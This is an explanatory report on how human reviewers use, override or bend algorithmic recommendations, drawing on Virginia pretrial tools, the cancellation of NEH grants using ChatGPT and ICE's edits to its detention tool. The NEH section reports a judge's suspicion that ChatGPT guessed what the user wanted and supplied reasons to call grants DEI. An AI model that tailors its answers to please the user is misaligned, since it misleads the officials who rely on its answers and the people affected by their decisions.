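# Human discretion over algorithmic decisions and the bias of human reviewers

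## How people decide on what an algorithm recommends

Courts, welfare offices, tax authorities, police forces and employers use algorithms to help make many decisions about individual people. An algorithm is a computational procedure that turns recorded facts into an output such as a risk score, a ranking or a proposed action. When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision. A *determination* is a decision about a particular person or application, such as to detain, reject or investigate. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the algorithm's output on a case and can accept or override it. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation.

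Most of the risk tools used in criminal courts rely on classical statistics, some of it from the 1990s, and very little modern machine learning, according to a research review in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Public bodies adopted such tools partly because a formula was supposed to be free of the prejudices of the official using it. Evidence then accumulated that the tools had biases of their own. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) point out in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that officials came to be seen as the safeguard against the tools. How well officials can guard against a tool's biases depends on who has *discretion*, the freedom of a person or office to choose among outcomes, including how to produce and use an algorithm's output.

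### From the question to the appeal

After an arrest in the United States, a court must decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the pretrial system, then focused on Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies use the same risk tool. Decisions there go through much the same stages as in a benefits office or a hiring department.

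Someone first has to decide what the algorithm should predict. Pretrial tools generally predict rearrest or failure to appear in court. Legislators, agencies and vendors make this choice long before the tool is used on any particular defendant, and the staff who use it may disagree with the choice. One officer told Riley that a homeless daily heroin user was safer in jail than outside. The tool's definition of risk does not include harm to oneself, so this officer overrode recommendations to release such people.

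People also influence the data an algorithm uses. In Virginia, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail, and a guard has to arrange the meeting. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected guards of falsely reporting that defendants had refused, to avoid the work. The defendant then reaches court without a score, which a judge may take as a refusal to cooperate. Officers also interpret defendants' answers differently. One of the tool's inputs is whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anybody who worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same office required 30 and did not count odd jobs. Another officer admitted that, when a defendant was close to getting a different recommendation, they went back over the entries for employment and drug history to see whether a change would alter the result. Riley counts this as a form of override, but it leaves no record of disagreement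 because the tool ends up giving the recommendation the officer wanted.

Tools that don't use an interview only move this discretion elsewhere. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, takes "prior violent conviction" as an input, so someone at the state or county level has to decide which local offences count as violent.

The score adds up points for facts that its designers choose and weight. For the Public Safety Assessment, they appear to have estimated nine weights statistically and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Such scores have some predictive power, but it is limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of pretrial tools that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one defendant who went on to reoffend and one who did not, a tool gives the higher score to the one who reoffended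 roughly 64 to 73 times in 100. A reviewer therefore has many errors to catch, if they can identify them.

Before a score can affect a decision, someone has to set a *threshold*, the score above which the tool flags a case. Lowering the threshold identifies more people who will do harm, but it also flags more people who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice "a normative rather than an empirical matter". This seems right, because data cannot establish how many needless detentions a community should accept to prevent one crime.

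The *recommendation* is the action an algorithm proposes, as distinct from the score behind it. Virginia uses a grid that combines the risk level with the type of charge to make its recommendations, so two defendants with the same score can receive opposite ones. The design of the grid therefore influences who goes to jail as much as the design of the score does.

In Virginia, a pretrial officer and then a judge review the algorithm's recommendation. The officer may replace it with a different one by giving a short written justification. State guidelines ask officers to do this in no more than 15 percent of cases, but some get around the limit by describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances to the court without a formal override. Practice varies widely. One officer believed that nobody should ever override the tool, while another in a neighbouring jurisdiction did so often enough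 that the state asked questions. Several recommended detention in rape or child abuse cases whatever the score, because they feared blame if a released defendant offended again. One said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". The judge, who makes the decision, therefore receives a recommendation that combines the formula's output with the officer's judgment and worry about press coverage.

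Regulators use the term *human oversight* for any arrangement in which people are meant to check, correct or stop an algorithmic system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a person may intervene by overriding, suspending or disregarding an output.

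The last stage is the appeal, where one exists. The person affected decides whether to appeal, and another official or a court decides whether to reopen the case. The British government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, a template with which public bodies describe their tools, has entries for appeals, the information the tool gives the decision-maker, the decisions people make and the training they need. Appeals also affect the agency's incentives. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) notes that an effective procedure makes a system bear part of the burden of its own errors, which would otherwise fall entirely on the people harmed by them.

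### Street-level bureaucrats and system designers

The standard account of front-line discretion comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who in 1980 used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with the public directly and have some freedom in how they do it. Lipsky argued that these officials are supposed to respond to each person individually but have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines for processing people in bulk. The routines are reasonably fair at best, and at worst they rest on favouritism and stereotypes. Either way, the officials' small choices add up to the policy that people experience. For a Virginia defendant who works 25 hours a week, the state's policy on employment is in effect the officer's interpretation of it.

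One criticism of Lipsky is that he leaves out managers. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that they too have significant discretion, and that their decisions shape how much the front line has. Algorithms strengthen this objection. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* recounts Bovens and Zouridis's 2002 thesis that computerisation moves discretion from the front line to the people who design the system. This disadvantages people with unusual cases, because a caseworker can't bend a rule for one family if relaxing it requires redesigning the software.

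*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, found many tools that flag cases or rank them by priority. Analysts still decide whether to open an investigation or dismiss a flag, but only after the software has strongly influenced which cases get their attention. The register contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags from one high-risk system.

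Overrides are also limited in number, which most research on them ignores. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who follows a default rule and can override it a fixed number of times over a period. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the value of keeping that override for later. For example, suppose a caseworker has one override for two successive cases. If half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer ten units on average, saving the override for the second case is worth five units, so the caseworker should use it on the first only if the gain exceeds five. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where places in transitional housing are scarce, override rates rose when departures freed places. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The paper treats this calendar pattern as descriptive, since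 staffing and intake schedules could also produce it. Whatever the cause, two households in the same position may fare differently because of the day they came in.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and algorithmic decisions can involve either. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who hires a man out of dislike for women in the workplace. *Disparate impact* is a neutral rule or practice that burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least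 six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer must then show a real need for the rule, such as reaching the top shelves, but the applicants can still win by showing that step stools would meet that need.

A reviewer who lets white defendants off more readily because they are white commits disparate treatment, while a threshold that excludes more of one group than another without good reason may count as disparate impact. In court, the plaintiff has to identify the practice that causes a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists.

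A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact law as far as possible, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that liability based on effects alone is unconstitutional. The opinion does not bind courts, and the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) notes that the liability comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the executive branch cannot repeal. According to the National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers* (2026), fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing disparate-impact law.

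### Four ways human bias enters

The choice of what an algorithm looks for can introduce bias before any reviewer sees a case. The US Internal Revenue Service selects tax returns for audit without knowing taxpayers' race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a refundable credit for low-paid workers, they attribute the gap largely to a policy decision to prioritize overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. If the agency instead targeted total unpaid tax and audited the same number of these claimants, the Black share of audits would fall and the agency would detect more noncompliance, though each audit would cost more.

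*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes a similar case in health care, where a system used predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness and so favoured other patients over Black patients in worse health. An employer could make the same mistake without a computer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a firm that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition counts against them even when they do the job better. Moving a risk tool's threshold can also widen or narrow the racial gap, even when race is not an input, because many of these tools use age and Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones.

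People also choose whom to check, and only those they check can be caught. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 residents, 50 of whom are offenders. If police check 300 random residents in North and 100 in South, they will find about 15 offenders in North and five in South, so their records will show three times as much crime in North. An algorithm trained on those records will rate North's residents as riskier, which seems to justify checking them more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that tests of risk tools deserve more trust when they use an outcome like a missed court date, because rearrest depends partly on police resources.

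Uneven overrides are a third route, and the only one that works entirely through the reviewer's decisions on individual cases. The evidence on them is mixed. In one study reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found no racial difference in how readily the staff of a child welfare office followed their tool.

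The fourth route is deference. A reviewer who accepts every output of an algorithm passes on every bias in it. *Automation bias* is following an algorithm's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Following a tool often is not enough to show this bias, since the tool may often be right. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) nevertheless gives the example of police in Durham, England, who often followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. It also describes an experiment that provides better evidence, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were also affected.

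According to the EDPS, people do not override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right and because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Judges seem less deferential. In the first randomised trial of a pretrial tool, they followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the research so far that judges rely on such tools too much. The French data protection authority, CNIL, warns in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that some reviewers make the opposite error and reject a system's suggestions on principle.

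Reviewers can also show *selective adherence*, following an algorithm's output more readily when it matches a stereotype they already hold. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that algorithms may make this worse than human advice would, because a prejudiced official can use an apparently neutral output to justify a decision they were already inclined to make. The best-known test of this idea comes from the Netherlands.

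### What overrides do to a gap between groups

A short formula shows how much reviewers can change. Let *r* be the share of a group whom the algorithm recommends for the adverse outcome, say detention. Let *a* be the share of those people whom reviewers let off, and *b* the share of everybody else to whom reviewers give the adverse outcome anyway. Then

final adverse rate = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*b*

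In a hypothetical example, an algorithm recommends detention for 200 of 1,000 defendants in group A (*r* = 20%). Reviewers release 60 of those 200 (*a* = 30%) and detain 40 of the other 800 (*b* = 5%), so 180 defendants, or 18 percent, are detained. Group B has the same number of defendants and the same *r*, but reviewers release only 15 percent of those recommended for detention and detain 10 percent of the rest, so 250 defendants, or 25 percent, are detained. The detention rates differ by seven percentage points even though the algorithm recommended detention at the same rate for both groups.

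| Case | Group | *r* | *a* | *b* | Final adverse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even algorithm, uneven overrides | A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 18% |
| | B | 20% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Uneven algorithm, even overrides | A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 18% |
| | B | 30% | 30% | 5% | 24.5% |
| Uneven algorithm, uneven overrides | A | 20% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| | B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 25% |

Of the seven points, three come from letting off fewer people in group B and four from adding more. Additions have a large effect because most people are not recommended for detention. With *r* at 20 percent, a one-point increase in *b* changes the final rate by 0.8 points, while a one-point increase in *a* changes it by only 0.2. An agency that tracks only how often its staff show leniency is therefore tracking the rate that has less effect per point.

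Reviewers who treat both groups alike will usually narrow an existing gap without trying to. When *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, the final gap is the algorithm's gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*), which in the table reduces ten points to six and a half. When reviewers always defer, *a* and *b* are both zero and the gap doesn't change. To close a gap completely, reviewers must override the algorithm at different rates for the two groups. In the table's last case, the algorithm recommends detention for 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. Reviewers release 15 percent of those recommended for detention in group A and 40 percent in group B. They also detain 10 percent of those recommended for release in each group, so 25 percent of both groups are detained.

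*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared the decisions staff made with an algorithm's help to those the algorithm alone would have made. It found that human oversight reduced gaps in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status.

The figures in the last case would be the same whether or not the reviewers were right. If they let people in group B off because of their group, that is disparate treatment, even if the equal totals are welcome. If they did it because they could see from the files that the tool was overrating group B, they were doing what oversight is for.

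The seven-point gap in the first case is just as ambiguous, because judges work with facts that are missing from the algorithm's data. If more defendants in group B had threatened a witness, and this was in the police report but not in the tool's inputs, reviewers would have a sound reason to detain more of them, and the gap would involve no prejudice. But the extra information people have is not always useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate case-specific facts that only a human sees from what they call noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, and judges are exposed to both.

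Overrides are hard to check against outcomes because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. The next best evidence is the reasons reviewers give. Virginia asks officers to put their reasons in writing, but only for formal overrides.

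## Two officials, a chatbot and 1,400 cancelled humanities grants

The person who makes a decision does not always write the reasons given for it. In April 2025 two officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. For hundreds of them, the reason on file was a sentence that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had generated from a short description of the project. Scholars and their associations sued. On 7 May 2026 federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. By then the lawsuit had revealed the officials' spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony, so almost every step of the cancellations is on record.

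### How the NEH normally awards and ends grants

Congress created the NEH in 1965 to support work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. The president appoints its chair with the Senate's consent. Peer reviewers assess each application, NEH staff make a recommendation, and then the National Council on the Humanities reviews the application. The president picks the Council's 26 private members for their knowledge of the humanities. The chair may not approve or reject an application before hearing from the Council, except for small grants or when the Council takes too long. Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the agency for about two decades, testified that chairs follow the Council more than 90 percent of the time.

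Taking a grant back was very rare. Wolfson could remember only "a couple" of cases, in which the grantees had broken the terms of their awards, and knew of none in which a new administration had cancelled a grant because it disliked the topic.

### From staff ratings to "Craziest Grants"

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose label for efforts to include people whom institutions have tended to shut out. In a second order that day, he targeted funding for what he called "gender ideology". In February he ordered agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting unit in the Executive Office of the President.

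NEH staff made the first review of the grants, before DOGE arrived. They rated each grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or gender ideology. These ratings did not themselves cancel any grants. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which sets out the scholars' side of the case, staff rated a book on Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land.

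Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh belonged to DOGE's "Small Agencies Team". Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Before they first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025, Fox had searched its grant descriptions for a list of keywords he called "Detection Codes". They included "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". The list had no equivalent terms for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual". Fox sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted these labels were subjective.

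One of the "craziest" grants was for a virtual-reality project about Indigenous culture at Mesa Verde National Park. Congress had told the NEH to support work on the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community", so the keyword "tribal" flagged projects that the statute names as worth funding. McMahon found no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the statute.

Also on 12 March, Cavanaugh sent the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. The grants had about $322 million left, and Cavanaugh wrote that this money could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate".

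### What Fox asked ChatGPT

Staff had rated 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning they saw no connection to the topics in the president's orders. Fox gave ChatGPT the description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no. Fox testified that the purpose was "to pull out anything related to DEI". He did not define DEI, did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term, and took no steps to prevent it from discriminating by race or sex. Neither official opened an application, a peer review or a project's website. They relied on the short descriptions in the spreadsheet, which Cavanaugh considered thorough.

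The words "at all" set the threshold for flagging a grant about as low as possible. Most work in the humanities deals with some group's culture or tries to reach a wider public, so without a definition to narrow the question, a link is easy to find. Three of the results show how this went wrong.

"How the City Became Plastic" was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes" and explained in one sentence that the industry had influenced municipal officials and affected waste management. The explanation mentions no social group, so it does not support the answer. Anyone who read it with any care would have seen the problem without knowing anything about the project.

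A whaling museum wanted to design a pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton. Its description promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, which ChatGPT said fits DEI principles. The output depended on that word, although the project had nothing to do with the policies the president was targeting.

A third grant was for the first complete scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome. The explanation for the "Yes" was that the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", which is true but irrelevant to the question.

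McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and the tool did return "No" for some grants. Asking a vague question with a very low threshold about a few lines of text may be enough to explain the errors. Somebody who had read the applications would probably have found them by checking a few dozen outputs, but there is no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh checked whether the explanations made sense.

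Other outputs were reasonable answers to the question. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. A more accurate tool would probably have flagged it too. The objection is that the documentary's subject was a bad reason to cancel its grant.

Fox then combined the two sources, marking a grant as DEI if ChatGPT had returned "Yes" or if staff had seen any risk of a connection. A "low" rating therefore appears to have counted the same as a "high" one. His spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI, but that figure mixes staff ratings with ChatGPT's output, so it does not give the share of grants that ChatGPT flagged. A column headed "DEI Rationale" held either ChatGPT's explanation verbatim or a note that the NEH had identified the connection.

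### Who made the decisions

McDonald received these lists without knowing that ChatGPT had produced many of the reasons. On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

The next day McDonald, the acting chair, objected in an email to Fox. He called the projects that staff had rated "N/A" "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and argued that grants should continue where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the two let the NEH's leaders propose exemptions only for grants unrelated to DEI, and only if the grant was about the American Revolution or its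 cancellation "would not reflect well" on the administration. McDonald was nominally the reviewer, but he could not override the list without permission from the people who had built it.

Fox and Cavanaugh also went through about 400 other grants from the Biden years that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They presumed each one was wasteful unless it fitted the new administration's priorities. One late addition to the cancellation list was a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall, a Catholic university. McDonald regarded the programme as neither DEI nor waste. In total, the officials listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

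ChatGPT therefore played a smaller part in the outcome than the 1,162 prompts might suggest. Cavanaugh had proposed recovering the Biden-era money on the day of the first meeting, and a "No" from ChatGPT did not protect a grant. The tool probably supplied reasons for cancellations that the two men would mostly have made anyway. Their behavior is closer to selective adherence than to automation bias, because they did not defer to the output when it went against them, though a policy goal rather than a stereotype guided which outputs they followed.

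Fox began sending the notices at the start of April from an email account outside the NEH's system. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name at the end of each one. The letter told grantees that the NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It also alleged, without giving details, that they had materially failed to comply with their grant terms. It did not mention DEI, the ratings or ChatGPT, so grantees had no way to learn why they had lost their money or to point out a mistake.

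Some grantees had already made plans around their awards. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 award for a book about a 1962 temple theft. Kadetsky's complaint alleges that the NEH required a year's leave from teaching, and the cancellation notice arrived four weeks before the grant was due to start. The NEH's chief information officer told another grantee that staff "didn't realize it was happening".

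### No authority to cancel

McMahon's first ground was that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. Congress gave the NEH's funding powers to its chair, and no statute gives DOGE any. An executive order can direct how officials use their powers, but it cannot create powers that Congress has withheld. The orders the government cited also left decisions to agency heads and gave DOGE only an advisory role. In a separate case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

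The government replied that McDonald had made the decisions, and McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon gave this claim no weight because the email of 1 April contradicted it, Fox had prepared the lists and sent the notices, and McDonald could not explain why some grants were kept when similar ones were cancelled.

Much of this objection would have disappeared if McDonald had personally chosen the same grants, although McMahon doubts that the statute lets even a chair revoke awards wholesale for ideological reasons. The other two grounds would have remained, because they concern why the grants were cancelled, regardless of who made the decision.

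### Discrimination by viewpoint

The second ground was the First Amendment. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may limit what a programme pays for. In 1991, for example, the Supreme Court let the government refuse to fund abortion counselling with federal family-planning money, because Congress had barred the use of those funds in programmes where abortion was a method of family planning. But NEH grants pay for the grantees' own speech, and the agency has grantees state that their views are not necessarily its own. In such a programme, the government may not withdraw money because it dislikes a view. McMahon found that it had done this, both because it thought the projects favoured DEI and because it associated them with the Biden administration.

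The government argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech and that voters had chosen an administration with new priorities. McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different projects in future. But DOGE had cancelled existing awards, using a test that Congress had not enacted and that conflicted with what Congress had asked the NEH to support.

McMahon argues that DEI is a viewpoint, that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, and that the filter could only serve to find views the government wanted to suppress. The definition is debatable. One could object that a question about DEI picks out subjects rather than opinions, since a historian of the Colfax Massacre need not hold any particular view about diversity policy. But the evidence of motive is strong. After the cancellations, DOGE announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America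 causes".

Many of the labels were wrong, but that also didn't matter, because a government that punishes someone for a view it mistakenly attributes to them is still punishing a view. The free-speech ruling therefore covers the history of plastics and the Roman laws as well as the documentary on Colfax.

### Discrimination by race and sex

The third ground was equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment guarantees against the federal government. This ground concerns disparate treatment based on which people a project was about, whatever the project argued. When the government classifies by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, it must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for sex is somewhat less strict but still demanding.

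The keyword list was direct evidence because it named groups. ChatGPT's explanations were further evidence, since many gave a project's focus on Black, Jewish or female subjects as the only reason for the flag. Fox also defended these results under oath. He agreed that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race", and that a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was DEI because it was "specifically focused on Jewish cultures" and on women's voices within them.

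ChatGPT gave opposite answers on two grants for work with veterans. It returned "Yes" for a series of discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and "No" for a reading programme on war literature for veterans, serving soldiers and other residents of West Texas, with the explanation that the programme "focuses on veterans". The main relevant difference was the ethnicity of the veterans. The list of grants to keep showed a similar pattern, with projects on Victorian poets and a German theologian but apparently none on Indigenous Americans.

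The government denied that it had classified anyone by a protected characteristic and said it cancelled the grants to promote merit and reduce waste. McMahon found no evidence that anybody had assessed merit, since nobody had read the applications, and held that a project's focus on Black or Jewish people has no bearing on whether it wastes money. McMahon thought the cancellations would have failed even the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only a rational link to a legitimate aim.

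The classification applied to the people a project studied, who were often not the people receiving the money. A white historian of the Colfax Massacre would have lost a grant just as a Black one would. McMahon treats selection by subject as a racial classification without addressing this difference, which may give the government an argument on appeal. The free-speech ruling does not depend on this difference.

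### Blaming the chatbot

The government's lawyers also argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to draw out context from the grant descriptions, and Fox called the chatbot's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and copied the results into the lists. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and then blames the software.

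When officials adopt an AI system's classifications in an official decision, those classifications become the government's own, regardless of whether the bias began in the model, the prompt or the person typing it. A careful review of each result might have saved the grants involving the Roman laws and the whale skeleton, but it would not have made the criterion lawful, because a reviewer who faithfully applies a discriminatory test still discriminates.

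### How discovery exposed the method

In July 2025, before the court had the details of DOGE's role or knew about ChatGPT, McMahon ruled that the plaintiffs had shown they were likely to win on free speech but not on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The parties then argued over the evidence. When a court reviews a federal agency's decision, it normally works from the administrative record, the documents the agency considered when it decided. The government first produced 27 documents as this record, all from the NEH. They did not set out the criteria for choosing grants or show that anyone had used keywords or ChatGPT.

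In December 2025 McMahon held that the record was incomplete and allowed discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can obtain the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government withheld another 96 as privileged until McMahon ordered their release in February 2026.

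With the new evidence, the plaintiffs won on the authority claim that had looked weak the summer before, and they added the equal protection claim, which relies heavily on Fox's keywords, ChatGPT's explanations and Fox's testimony. Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al* reports that in March 2026 McMahon ruled that the scholarly groups could repost videos of the DOGE depositions online, which let the public see more of the evidence.

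Discovery worked here partly because Fox kept a spreadsheet with a stated reason for each grant that ChatGPT had flagged. The Virginia officer who adjusted entries to change a defendant's recommendation left no such record for a court to find. Some evidence in the grants case was still lost. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The scholarly societies asked for sanctions, but McMahon refused because they had won without the missing messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hide evidence.

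### The appeal and the money

The judgment voided the termination notices and barred the government from enforcing them or using them as grounds to reallocate the money. Because Fox and Cavanaugh had applied the same process to everybody, McMahon extended the relief to other affected grantees as a class. Such a class is harder to form when many local managers each used their own judgment.

The judgment did not order the government to pay the grants immediately. Federal law sends most claims for money under government contracts to the specialist Court of Federal Claims, and the government argued that the whole dispute belonged there. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's powers, and wanted the notices set aside. This looks like the part of the ruling most open to challenge. The Supreme Court sided with the government on similar arguments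 about cancelled grants in two emergency orders in 2025, although those cases rested on a different statute and McMahon read the orders narrowly.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026. A month later, McMahon ordered it to set aside 2.5 percent of the grant money for the plaintiffs' possible legal fees. They had asked for 15 percent. The order was meant to preserve a share before all the money went to grantees, so at least some of it was apparently still unpaid in August, though how much is unclear. The societies have also pursued their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, which McMahon had removed from the case in 2025. The American Council of Learned Societies' *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026) gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument.

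## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

Managers can make a choice for all their staff by editing the tool the staff consult. In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports people for immigration violations, removed "release" from the recommendations its detention software could make.

### What the tool does

ICE can detain a person while an immigration court decides whether to deport them. Congress has made detention mandatory for some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE may choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500, and release without payment. Regulations require ICE to decide case by case whether the person is likely to flee or to endanger others. The person must convince the officer that they are unlikely to do either, so an officer in doubt can lawfully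 detain them.

The Obama administration introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013. The idea came from Dora Schriro, a former head of Arizona's prisons, who wanted ICE to concentrate on high-risk people and detain fewer people overall. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) counts more than 100 factors in the tool. Some record special vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy or serious mental illness, and others establish whether detention is mandatory. The rest are used to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. The danger rating comes mainly from criminal records. The flight rating originally gave weight to family ties, a stable address and having a lawyer. Officers asked about these in an interview.

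The tool combined these results into one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain with a suggested bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. An officer then had to agree with the recommendation or give reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision. Both could choose a stricter or more lenient outcome than the tool recommended. ICE did not show the ratings to the detained person, their lawyer or the immigration judge who might later review the detention, so nobody outside the agency could point out a mistake in them.

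### Editing the tool to suit its users

In the first year, ICE officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the tool's decisions, according to official figures in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6 percent.

That fall does not mean the tool had become better at predicting risk. Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, and their *Manipulating Risk* (2020) found that ICE had raised the scores for some offences and moved the thresholds between risk levels to reduce overrides. The tool now gave a medium danger rating to people it would once have rated low. In a report on New York, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) argue that ICE judged the tool by how often staff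 overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to match what staff preferred. A low override rate can therefore mean either that reviewers trust a good tool or that someone has changed the tool to match their decisions.

The staff seem to have preferred detention. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers and supervisors disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones. They call this gap "punitive bias". The gap alone does not prove bias, since a tool that underestimated risk more often than it overestimated it would produce the same pattern. It is harder to explain in that way why officers' rate of disagreement rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. Their union endorsed Donald Trump in that campaign. The mix of cases may account for some of the rise, because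 the study also found that officers reacted to the other cases in their workload.

In November 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would focus on people with convictions and on recent arrivals, and in February 2015 ICE rewrote the tool's scoring to match. Date of entry became the main determinant of flight risk, so recent arrivals could no longer get a low rating, whatever their family ties. The tool also stopped suggesting bond for anyone.

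The effect in New York was large. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analysed ICE's records on behalf of detainees who were suing the agency. He had earlier worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The New York office detained 60 percent of people without bond in 2014 and 92 percent in 2015, before Trump took office. The number of cases also halved in 2015, so part of the increase may reflect a change in whom ICE was arresting.

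### The change of 5 June 2017

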